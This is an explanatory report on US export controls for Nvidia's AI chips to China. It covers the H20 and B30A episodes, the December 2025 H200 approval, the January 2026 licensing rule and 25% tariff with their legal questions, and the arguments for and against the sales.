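# The Trump administration's approval of Nvidia H200 sales to China

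## Chip export controls, the H20 and the refused B30A, up to November 2025

The United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, has tried to keep selling there throughout, and in 2025 the matter reached President Donald Trump personally. The dispute involves three Nvidia chips. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit the export limits. The B30A was a reported successor with about half the power of Nvidia's best chip, and the White House reportedly refused it in November 2025. Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide and did not design it for China. On 8 December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the sales going to the US government. The H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B30A belongs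 to the newer Blackwell generation.

### What the controls restrict

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and each use of the model takes more. AI chips do this arithmetic in parallel, but the biggest models now need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies also need chips for research, which accounted for most of the computing power that OpenAI used in 2024. The computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations.

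The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and grants licences, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, and equipment for making advanced chips. BIS gave a military reason for the controls, and its 2023 release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* listed faster military decisions, electronic warfare and surveillance among the uses officials feared.

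The 2022 test measured both how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could get around it by slowing the links. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling the chips as the A800 and H800; the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS concluded that China could still buy chips good enough to train models close to the cutting edge, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test and tightened the rest.

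A controlled chip can still go to China if BIS grants a licence. But BIS reviews these applications under a presumption of denial, so officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. The same presumption applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The main alternative is case-by-case review, where officials judge each application on its merits against stated conditions.

The 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

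TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the basic step of AI arithmetic. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations, so TPP is the data-sheet speed times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest product counts. The rule excludes the doubled speeds Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

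The H20 can perform about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the H200 about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of 2,368 for the H20 and 15,832 for the H200. The H200's TPP is therefore 6.7 times the H20's, consistent with McGuire's "over six times".

The main control covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. BIS added a lower tier for chips just below these limits, where the exporter must notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needs a licence. That tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 fell below the thresholds for both tiers. Its TPP is 2,368, and its density is only about 2.9 because Nvidia made it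 by disabling parts of a very large Hopper processor (814 square millimetres). The H200's TPP is more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

TPP leaves out memory, where the two chips are much closer. The H20 launched with 96 gigabytes, which it can read at 4.0 terabytes a second; the H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads at 4.8. This matters most when running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again to produce each new word or piece of a word. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H20 can read through them about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times. For a single user, the H200 is then perhaps a fifth faster, despite having nearly seven times the processing power, so a chip with a low TPP can still be good at serving users. In training, the chip does far more arithmetic on each number it reads, and the H200's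 advantage is much closer to the full ratio.

### The H20: blocked, released and unwanted

The US government targeted this strength in 2025. On 9 April it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) disclosed the order in a stock-market filing, which said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia (2025) eventually booked a smaller charge than that headline figure, $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s.

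The block lasted about three months. In July, after a White House meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration told Nvidia and AMD that it would let the sales resume. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called the decision a sharp break from Biden-era controls. In August Trump added the condition that the two companies give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China.

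It was unclear whether the government could lawfully take the money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. The arrangement was still not final in November, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

By then the more immediate obstacle was the Chinese government. Over the summer, Chinese state media had alleged that Nvidia's chips were a security risk. Regulators asked the company to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denies, and officials cautioned Chinese firms against buying it. Nvidia's August results showed no H20 sales to China (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*). In October, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% in 2022 to almost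 nothing.

Accounts differ on why Beijing turned away the H20, which Chinese companies had been buying in quantity. McGuire thought the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. In *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, two unnamed people said that China saw the H20 as far behind Blackwell and expected domestic chips to catch up with it soon. One of them said that China would still consider the B30A, which is equally consistent with a bargaining position and with a government that wanted foreign chips only where its own industry had no substitute.

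### The B30A

Nvidia never put the B30A on sale or published its specifications, so most of the details about the chip below come from unnamed sources. On 11 August Trump said he might allow Nvidia to sell China a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. Eight days later a Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025), described a specific chip, citing two people briefed on the matter. Nvidia's flagship, the B300, joins two pieces of processor silicon in one package. The B30A would have one, and so about half the computing power, but would keep fast memory and Nvidia's high-speed links between chips. The two people said Nvidia hoped to send samples to Chinese customers in September.

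Nvidia did not confirm the chip's design, saying only that it evaluates a variety of products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he had heard Huang pitch the president on a new chip. Kurtenbach (2025) reported in *It’s up to, of course, the United States government* that Huang, asked about the B30A on 22 August, confirmed he was discussing a new chip for China with the administration.

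*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) is the fullest analysis of what the B30A would have meant. Published on 25 October by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, it used the press reports to estimate that the chip would have a TPP of 30,000 and memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second. That TPP is more than 12 times the H20's and almost double that of the H100, an earlier Hopper flagship. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, has less than half the B30A's estimated TPP and memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second. The B30A would also have given 2.9 times as much processing power per dollar of purchase price.

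Selling China a chip with half the B300's performance would do little to hold back buyers who could afford twice as many. The reported prices were about $22,500 for a B30A and $53,000 for a B300. The Institute assumed that matching a B300 cluster with B30As would take 1.1 times the spending on servers, twice the spending on networking and 0.8 times the spending on energy. Weighting these by their usual shares of a cluster's cost (71%, 19% and 10%) gave a total of 1.24, so a Chinese lab would pay roughly a fifth to a quarter more for the same capability. The Institute thought state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

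The Institute then estimated how much new computing power each country would acquire in 2026, measured in units of one B300. US companies would produce 6.89 million units and Chinese companies 167,000. American buyers would take three quarters of the US chips not sold to China, and partner countries would take the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 5.17 million units and China 167,000, a lead of 31 to 1. If China bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which was its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, it would gain another 1.13 million units and the US lead would fall to 4 to 1. The Institute ran each export case twice, once assuming chipmakers could expand production to meet Chinese demand and once assuming they could not.

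| Case for 2026 | US lead if production expands | US lead if production is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, smuggling at the 2024 rate | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All US chipmakers sell heavily to China | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The Institute's summary cites the drop from 31 to 4, which makes its argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Smuggling was already happening, so the fairer starting point is about 12. Going from 12 to 4 is still a large loss. The ratios also cover only one year's new chips, not those already installed, and the Institute assumed that Beijing would let its companies buy in bulk, which it was not then doing with the H20. The exercise does show clearly how much depends on quantity, because China's own output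 is so small in these estimates that even a modest share of Nvidia's would far exceed it.

Trump raised expectations of Blackwell sales to China on 29 October, the day before he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, by saying "We'll be speaking about Blackwells." Bloomberg's *Nvidia Soars as Trump Fuels Hopes of China Blackwell Sales* (2025) reported that he called the chip "super duper" and that Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell. He said access to the Chinese market was between China and Nvidia, with the United States as a kind of referee.

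The Wall Street Journal reported an explanation on 3 November, citing unnamed current and former officials. Trump had wanted to raise Huang's request with Xi, according to the opening of the story in AllSides' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China* (2025). According to the text on Magzter, nearly all his senior advisers opposed it, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick, who had warmly praised Huang in August. They argued that the sales would strengthen China's AI data centres and threaten US security, and Trump dropped the subject.

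The result relieved the China hawks, the politicians and officials of both parties who want tighter limits on technology sales to China. Hours after the meeting, lawmakers introduced a House bill that would require chipmakers to serve American customers before buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries (Hawkins and Xiao, 2025, *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China*). An earlier version had passed the Senate.

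On 4 November the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration was not interested in selling "the most advanced Blackwell chip" to China "at this time", according to The Wire China. Read strictly, her statement ruled out the B300 but not the B30A. Two days later the technology news site The Information reported that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not permit sales of the B30A either. The report, relayed in Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), cited three unnamed people and said several Chinese customers already had samples. The Decoder wrote that a White House official had confirmed the ban.

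The refusal was unusual because BIS had no application to reject. Huang had said the week before that Nvidia had not applied for any licence to sell Blackwell chips to China. In response to the report, Nvidia said it had "zero share" of China's data-centre market and left that market out of its forecasts. Huang told the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race. The decision applied to Blackwell chips and did not settle whether Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about half the B30A's estimated TPP but a fifth more memory bandwidth.

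## The December 2025 announcement and the January 2026 licensing rule

Trump announced on Truth Social on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025). He had actually typed "$25%", and a White House official confirmed that he meant a percentage, The Express Tribune (2025) reported. In August he had asked for 15% on the H20.

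The post excluded Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the next generation, Rubin. Trump said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. He also said he had told Xi Jinping about the decision and that Xi had "responded positively". He complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" chips that nobody wanted (The National, 2025).

Trump gave no quantity and no conditions beyond a promise to protect national security (Pakistan Today, 2025). His post also had no legal force, so an H200 bound for China still needed a licence, and BIS still reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. Two documents changed this five weeks later. BIS issued a new licensing rule on 13 January 2026, and Trump signed a tariff proclamation the next day. Both took effect on 15 January.

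### What the rule changed

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, is only just below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose 21,000 to include it.

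Exporters still need a licence, and BIS can refuse one. BIS can also rewrite the rule without notice or public comment, because export control law exempts the agency from the usual procedure. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, therefore described the rule as a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

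BIS kept the presumption of denial for several kinds of shipment:

- H200s sent to China directly from Taiwan or any other country. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review.
- Transfers of the chips from one holder to another inside China.
- Exports to Chinese-headquartered companies' sites outside China, such as a data centre in Malaysia.
- Exports to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.
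- Chips that exceed either limit, and applications without the required certifications.

### The conditions

An exporter must make nine certifications, which the law firm Covington (2026) sets out in plain language. In the first, which is mostly disclosure, the exporter tells BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers, gives the chip's specifications, and explains any changes since launch.

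Under the supply condition, Nvidia must show that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, including Blackwell chips as well as H200s. It must also certify that the Chinese orders will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both the H200 and Blackwell on its four-nanometre process, as CNAS pointed out, so the two compete for the same production lines. One of the main arguments over the rule was whether anyone could honestly sign this certification.

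An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before each shipment leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, no owner from China or another arms-embargoed country, and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample that it picks from a batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

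BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the laboratory testing as covering "performance and security". But the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm technical capabilities and functions, such as TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links to other chips, so a chip could pass without being checked for security flaws.

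The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No company on the US government's main trade blacklist, the Entity List, can take part in the sale. These restrictions also cover remote access, since a Chinese cloud company could otherwise buy the chips legally and rent them to the army. The exporter must therefore describe to BIS how the buyer screens its customers and what physical security measures the buyer has. It must also list the intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries.

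If the buyer rents out computing power, the restrictions also cover the models that customers train on the chips. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese lab from renting H200s, training a model on them and publishing the weights for anyone to download, which is how DeepSeek releases its models. It is unclear whether BIS intended this.

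### The 50% cap

The rule also limits volume. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau cannot exceed half the total TPP of the same model shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the first commercial US shipment to the date of the licence application. Because both totals refer to the same chip, the limit is equivalent to half the number of units shipped to American customers for domestic use.

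CNAS worked through the figures for the H200. It estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million of them and assumed that 85% went to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 = 1,700,000 sold in the United States

1,700,000 × 0.5 = 850,000 allowed to China

The same calculation for the MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s, for a total of nearly 900,000. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates about 1 million H200s because it treats all 2 million as American sales. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) also estimated a maximum of 1 million chips. These numbers are rough. The 85% is the US share of the world's AI computing power outside China in early 2025, which CNAS used as a stand-in for sales. Nvidia knows the real figure and must report it to BIS when it applies for a license.

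The cap is cumulative, so it works more like a one-off allowance than an annual quota. If American customers bought another 100,000 H200s, China could buy another 50,000. But American buyers had largely switched to Blackwell by 2025, and CNAS expected the total to grow very little.

Each chip model has its own cap, however. Nvidia's H100 and several older AMD chips are also below the performance limits, and CNAS estimated that China could acquire the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed all of them. CNAS did not expect BIS to do so, because the accompanying tariff covers only the H200 and MI325X and the government would earn nothing on the rest. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the think tank IAPS also took the tariff as a sign that the administration meant to approve only those two.

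### Would the B30A qualify?

Trump's post excluded Blackwell chips by name, but the BIS rule does not mention them, so a Blackwell chip's eligibility for case-by-case review depends on its specifications and sales history.

The Institute for Progress put the B30A's TPP at 30,000 and its memory bandwidth at 4,000 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth is well under the limit of 6,500, but the TPP is 43% over the limit of 21,000. The rule joins the two limits with "and", so a chip has to be under both, and the B30A would stay under the presumption of denial. McGuire's summary joined them with "or", which would have exempted the B30A from that presumption because of its bandwidth.

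The result depends on Blackwell's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips lack. A TPP of 30,000 corresponds to 7,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the B300 is three times as fast at 4-bit as at 8-bit. If the same ratio holds for the B30A, its 8-bit speed would be 2,500 trillion operations a second:

4-bit: 7,500 × 4 = 30,000

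8-bit: 2,500 × 8 = 20,000

The higher figure counts, so the B30A fails. But if Nvidia disabled the 4-bit hardware, the chip would score about 20,000 and fall below both limits. Most AI training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic in late 2025, according to IFP, so the modified chip would lose little of its value for training.

Even without Trump's exclusion, the rule's sales conditions would block a Blackwell chip made only for China, such as the B30A. According to BIS's summary, the rule covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States at publication, and Nvidia had not put the B30A on sale anywhere. The cap would also block it, because sales to China can't exceed half of American sales, and the B30A had none. A future administration could change either the rule or the policy.

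### How the government collects the 25%

The Commerce Department confirmed almost immediately that it would collect the money as a tariff, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA can now sell its high-end AI chips*. A tariff is a tax on imports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would not normally ship chips to China through the United States.

The BIS rule gives Nvidia a reason to send the chips through the United States, because only exports from there qualify for case-by-case review and the laboratory test has to take place there. Nvidia therefore imports the chips from Taiwan and pays the tariff, the laboratory tests a sample, and Nvidia exports the chips to China under its licence.

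Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. Lutnick had submitted his findings on 22 December, two weeks after the H200 announcement. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) summarises his findings that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and that its dependence on foreign suppliers is a security risk.

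The tariff itself is extremely narrow. It covers two bands of chips, which the law firm White & Case set out in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Band that contains the H200 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Band that contains the MI325X | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Even within these bands, Trump exempted chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector from the tariff. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses. The tariff therefore applies mostly to chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers, and White & Case concluded that it was aimed at chips imported for the China test.

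The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund of duties that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. Without that clause, Nvidia might have recovered most of the duty once the chips left for China.

Trump had described the payment as a share of sales, but customs officers charge the 25% on the value of the chips when the chips enter the United States. The two amounts match only if that value equals the price the Chinese customer pays.

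### Is the tariff legal?

Routing the chips through the United States allows the government to charge an import tariff, which on paper is neither an export tax nor a licence fee. This is an attempt to get around two prohibitions that had already cast doubt on its demand for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, bars any fee "in connection with" a licence application.

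Lawyers disagree about whether the scheme is lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) set out arguments on both sides and called the outcome uncertain. Vivian Dong's *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) argued that the scheme is plainly unlawful and called for someone to sue. Dong is a former litigator who works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology.

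Under the Export Clause, the government can argue that it collects the money at import, that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a chip made in America and sold to China would not be subject to it. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, but it has struck down taxes on export paperwork and on insurance for export shipments because they burdened exporting itself. Here the exemptions cover nearly every domestic use, and the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it. The government could try to defend the charge as a fee for services, but such a fee has to track the cost of the service, and this one rises with the value of the chips.

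Dong thought the detour made the constitutional case against the 25% stronger than the case against the 15% on H20s. Nvidia could ship H20s straight from Taiwan, so the government could argue that they were never "exported from any State", but H200s leave from American soil.

The dispute over the licence fee is about the meaning of "in connection with". Opponents say that the phrase covers a charge under a different law if a company must pay it to get a licence. Trump has helped their case by describing the payment as part of a deal. He said "we're allowing them to do it", but that the United States gets 25% of the chips' dollar value. The government again replies that the tariff and the licences do not overlap perfectly. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, so neither side has a precedent.

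Section 232 itself is the government's strongest legal ground, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that the statute allows charges on imports. When the Court struck down Trump's tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in February 2026, it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise duties. Courts have generally deferred to presidents on Section 232, and few people have brought significant challenges to Trump's recent uses of it, according to a commentary published by WITA, a Washington trade association. However, the statute lets the president adjust imports in response to a security threat, and it is hard to see how taxing chips that stop briefly for a test reduces American dependence on foreign suppliers. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a court might see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", rather than imposing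 tariffs to adjust imports, as the statute allows.

The objections look strong on substance, but a court can only rule on them if someone with standing (a legally recognised injury) sues. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, but it has little reason to sue because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Dong proposed other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, American buyers facing longer waits, and states that would collect less tax on Nvidia's profits. For most of them, she argued that the government would not have granted the licences without the payment, so any harm from the licences is traceable to the payment. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that anyone would have standing. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the payments, but they asked the court for access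 to company records rather than to strike down the arrangement.

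## The case for the sales and the case against

Supporters of the H200 sales thought the United States would gain more by keeping China dependent on American chips than it would lose by strengthening Chinese AI. Opponents thought chips were the one part of AI where China was well behind, and that selling them would give up that advantage. Much of the disagreement is about how many good AI chips Chinese companies can make themselves.

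In April 2026 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended the sales at length in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel said he was undecided but would argue the other side.

### Keeping developers on Nvidia's software

Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving their work to other chips takes effort. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that China contributes more open models (which anyone can download) than any other country. Those models were built on Nvidia's technology. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, he argued, their models will run best on those chips, and customers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia who adopt the models will buy the chips too. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

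Patel doubted the lock-in was that strong. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and years of Tesla and iPhone sales in China did not stop Chinese carmakers and phone makers from taking over their home market. Huang replied that drivers can change car brands overnight, whereas computing platforms are hard to replace and most people don't want to try.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu argued that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and intends to do without it later. IFP took Huang's argument more seriously, accepting that a total ban might push Huawei's chips towards expert labs such as DeepSeek, whose engineers would then improve Huawei's software. But the Chinese government had already made DeepSeek use Huawei chips even though it owned Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek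 failed to complete a training run as a result. Selling China more Nvidia chips is therefore unlikely to keep its developers on CUDA.

### Competing with Huawei in China

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wanted American chips to take sales from Huawei. He first made this argument about the H20, in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), and later backed the same strategy for the H200. He nonetheless told Bloomberg in October 2025 that he considered himself a China hawk. The think tank ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supported the strategy, arguing that cutting off American suppliers speeds up Chinese chipmakers' progress by giving them a market without competition.

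IFP replied that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so Nvidia's chips would add to Huawei's rather than replace them. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei by telling state-backed buyers what to purchase. IFP cited a forecast that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, would make about 2.75 times as many Huawei AI processors in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, and saw no reason why H200 sales would slow that growth.

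The strategy also needed Beijing's cooperation. Huang said on 3 December 2025 that he was unsure whether China would accept the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). On 12 December, four days after the announcement, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips," and attributed this to a desire for "semiconductor independence" (Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). If he was right, Beijing would let in only as many H200s as its own industry could withstand, and Huawei would keep its protected market.

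### Jobs and research money

Nvidia said on the day of the announcement that the decision would "support high paying jobs and manufacturing in America" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). ITIF said that revenue from China would pay for research into the next generation of chips, and opposed the government's 25% cut because it would undermine that benefit. McGuire argued that the sales would bring only modest gains to a handful of chip companies and expose every other American technology company to more Chinese competition.

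The financial gain from the sales depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. Huang told Patel in April, "We have a shortage of GPUs", the kind of chip Nvidia sells. In a shortage, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else. The H200 competes with Blackwell for memory and production lines, and IFP noted that a silicon wafer used for Blackwell yields more computing power, and probably more profit, than one used for H200s. The financial case is therefore strongest for H200s already in stock and weakest for new ones.

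### Is Huawei already comparable?

The administration reportedly reasoned that selling the H200 carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cited one person familiar with the deliberations, who said officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, officials looked in particular at Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system and concluded that the company could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Administration aides said the policy would keep American buyers about 18 months ahead (Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*).

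Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, according to IFP. The processing power figure implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C. The gap is probably wider in practice. McGuire cited DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as the H100, which has the same processing power as the H200 but less memory bandwidth.

Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips. CloudMatrix has 384 910Cs, while Nvidia's GB200 rack, its closest equivalent, has 72 Blackwell chips with a TPP of about 40,000 each:

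384 × 12,000 = 4.6 million

72 × 40,000 = 2.9 million

On paper, the Huawei system is about 1.6 times as powerful as an Nvidia system that China cannot legally buy. The officials were right that Huawei had a comparable product, but the Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei's supply is limited. Bloomberg had reported plans for 600,000 910C chips in 2026, enough for about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems. McGuire estimated that even on his most aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

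Under those aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, double McGuire's median case. He assumed Nvidia would make 4.5 million and then 6.75 million. Huawei's 2026 output would still be only about 4% of Nvidia's, measured by total computing power. The officials' figure of a "few million" would not raise that share by much. McGuire counted 3 million H200s as about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output, and a 910C has about three quarters of an H200's processing power, so 3 million 910Cs would be about 7%.

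The officials' estimate matters much more for judging how much H200 sales would add to China's own supply. The table compares sales of 1 million H200s to China, roughly the maximum under the January rule, with different estimates of Chinese production in 2026. It converts all figures to H200 equivalents by processing power and counts "a few million" as 3 million.

| Estimate of Chinese production in 2026 | Equivalent in H200s | Increase from 1 million H200s |
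| --- | --- | --- |
| McGuire, January 2026 | 400,000 | 250% |
| CNAS | under 450,000 | over 220% |
| IFP | 630,000 | 160% |
| Administration officials | 2.3 million | 44% |

The sales would be a useful supplement to Chinese production if the officials' estimate of that production is right, but would more than double the computing power China adds in a year if the outside analysts are right. The analysts explained their estimates in detail, with reasons including shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking equipment. The officials' figure is known publicly only from one unnamed person, and nobody has published the calculation behind it.

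### Does China have enough computing power anyway?

Huang went further than the administration. Patel asked him whether it would be dangerous for China to have the chips to train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies of it. Anthropic had just withheld Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China already has in abundance. He said China also has plenty of electricity and empty data centres, so it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

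Patel replied that there is no point at which more computing power stops helping. He cited estimates that China had about a tenth as much as the United States. He argued that more chips would let Chinese labs reach a given capability sooner and run many more copies of a model, and that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Anthropic's lead had given American companies time to fix their software before anyone else had such a model. Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have the most, but called it "childish" to suggest that any sales at all would lose the race, a claim Patel had not made.

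When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions". Public estimates for 2025 are far lower. McGuire cited estimates of 200,000 from the US Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Counting dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a chip, instead of finished chips could explain some of the gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies in 2025 but had enough high-bandwidth memory for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

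Premier Li Qiang and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, have also complained of a shortage, naming US chip controls as a constraint on Chinese AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They have an interest in getting the controls lifted, but DeepSeek also mentioned the shortage in a technical paper in December 2025. Huang explained Chinese demand by saying that Nvidia's chips are better. He then conceded the main point to Patel: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" His case depends on the benefits to the American chip industry outweighing the harm of supplying China with compute.

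### How far would the US lead fall?

The H200, a Hopper chip, was old by the standards of American labs but still useful. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips. Huang said in April 2026 that Hopper chips had trained most of the models then in use. He meant that China could manage with older technology, but the same fact means that the H200 is good enough for serious work.

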